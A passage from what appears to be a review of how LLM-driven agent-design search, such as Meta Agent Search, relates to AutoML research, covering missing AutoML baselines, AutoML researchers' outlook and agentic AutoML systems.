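The change of vocabulary can't fully explain why comparisons with AutoML methods are missing. Hu and colleagues use AutoML's terms and cite its literature, yet their main experiments compare Meta Agent Search only with hand-designed agents and OPRO. One practical reason may be that a tuner such as SMAC needs a list of settings to tune and can't write a Python program. Simpler controls would still be possible, such as having the language model write the same number of agents without seeing any earlier ones.

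Some researchers on agents still discuss AutoML. *AgentRxiv* (2025), on agents that do research together, describes AutoML in its background section and notes that many AutoML systems built on language models are tested on Kaggle's machine learning competitions. Wu, Xu and colleagues relate recursive self-improvement to AutoML, meta-learning and program search, and state its goals alongside those of the other three.

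### Where AutoML researchers see their field now

In *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), Alexander Tornede and colleagues, most of them AutoML researchers, expected language models to make AutoML tools easier to use and AutoML to improve language models. One obstacle they saw was that training a large model costs too much to repeat for many candidates. Scaffold searches avoid this problem because they can score a candidate without training a model.

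Ferreira and colleagues reached a similar view by experiment, concluding that language models work best as a "complement to classical optimizers, not as a replacement". They based this mainly on the results of Centaur, their combination of the two. The comparison covered one task and left out strong methods from both sides, including AutoML methods that stop weak candidates early, such as Hyperband and BOHB, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves programs. The conclusion is therefore better supported for tuning a fixed list of settings than for designing new algorithms.

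Agents are also taking over work inside AutoML. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) cites a number of such systems, including AutoML-GPT from 2023 and AutoML-Agent, in which several agents build a complete pipeline. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) uses agents to configure the step of genetic programming that selects which programs reproduce. Ferreira and colleagues also mention LLaMA-ES, which uses language models to choose the settings of CMA-ES. Hutter and colleagues had earlier used a second copy of ParamILS to tune ParamILS itself.
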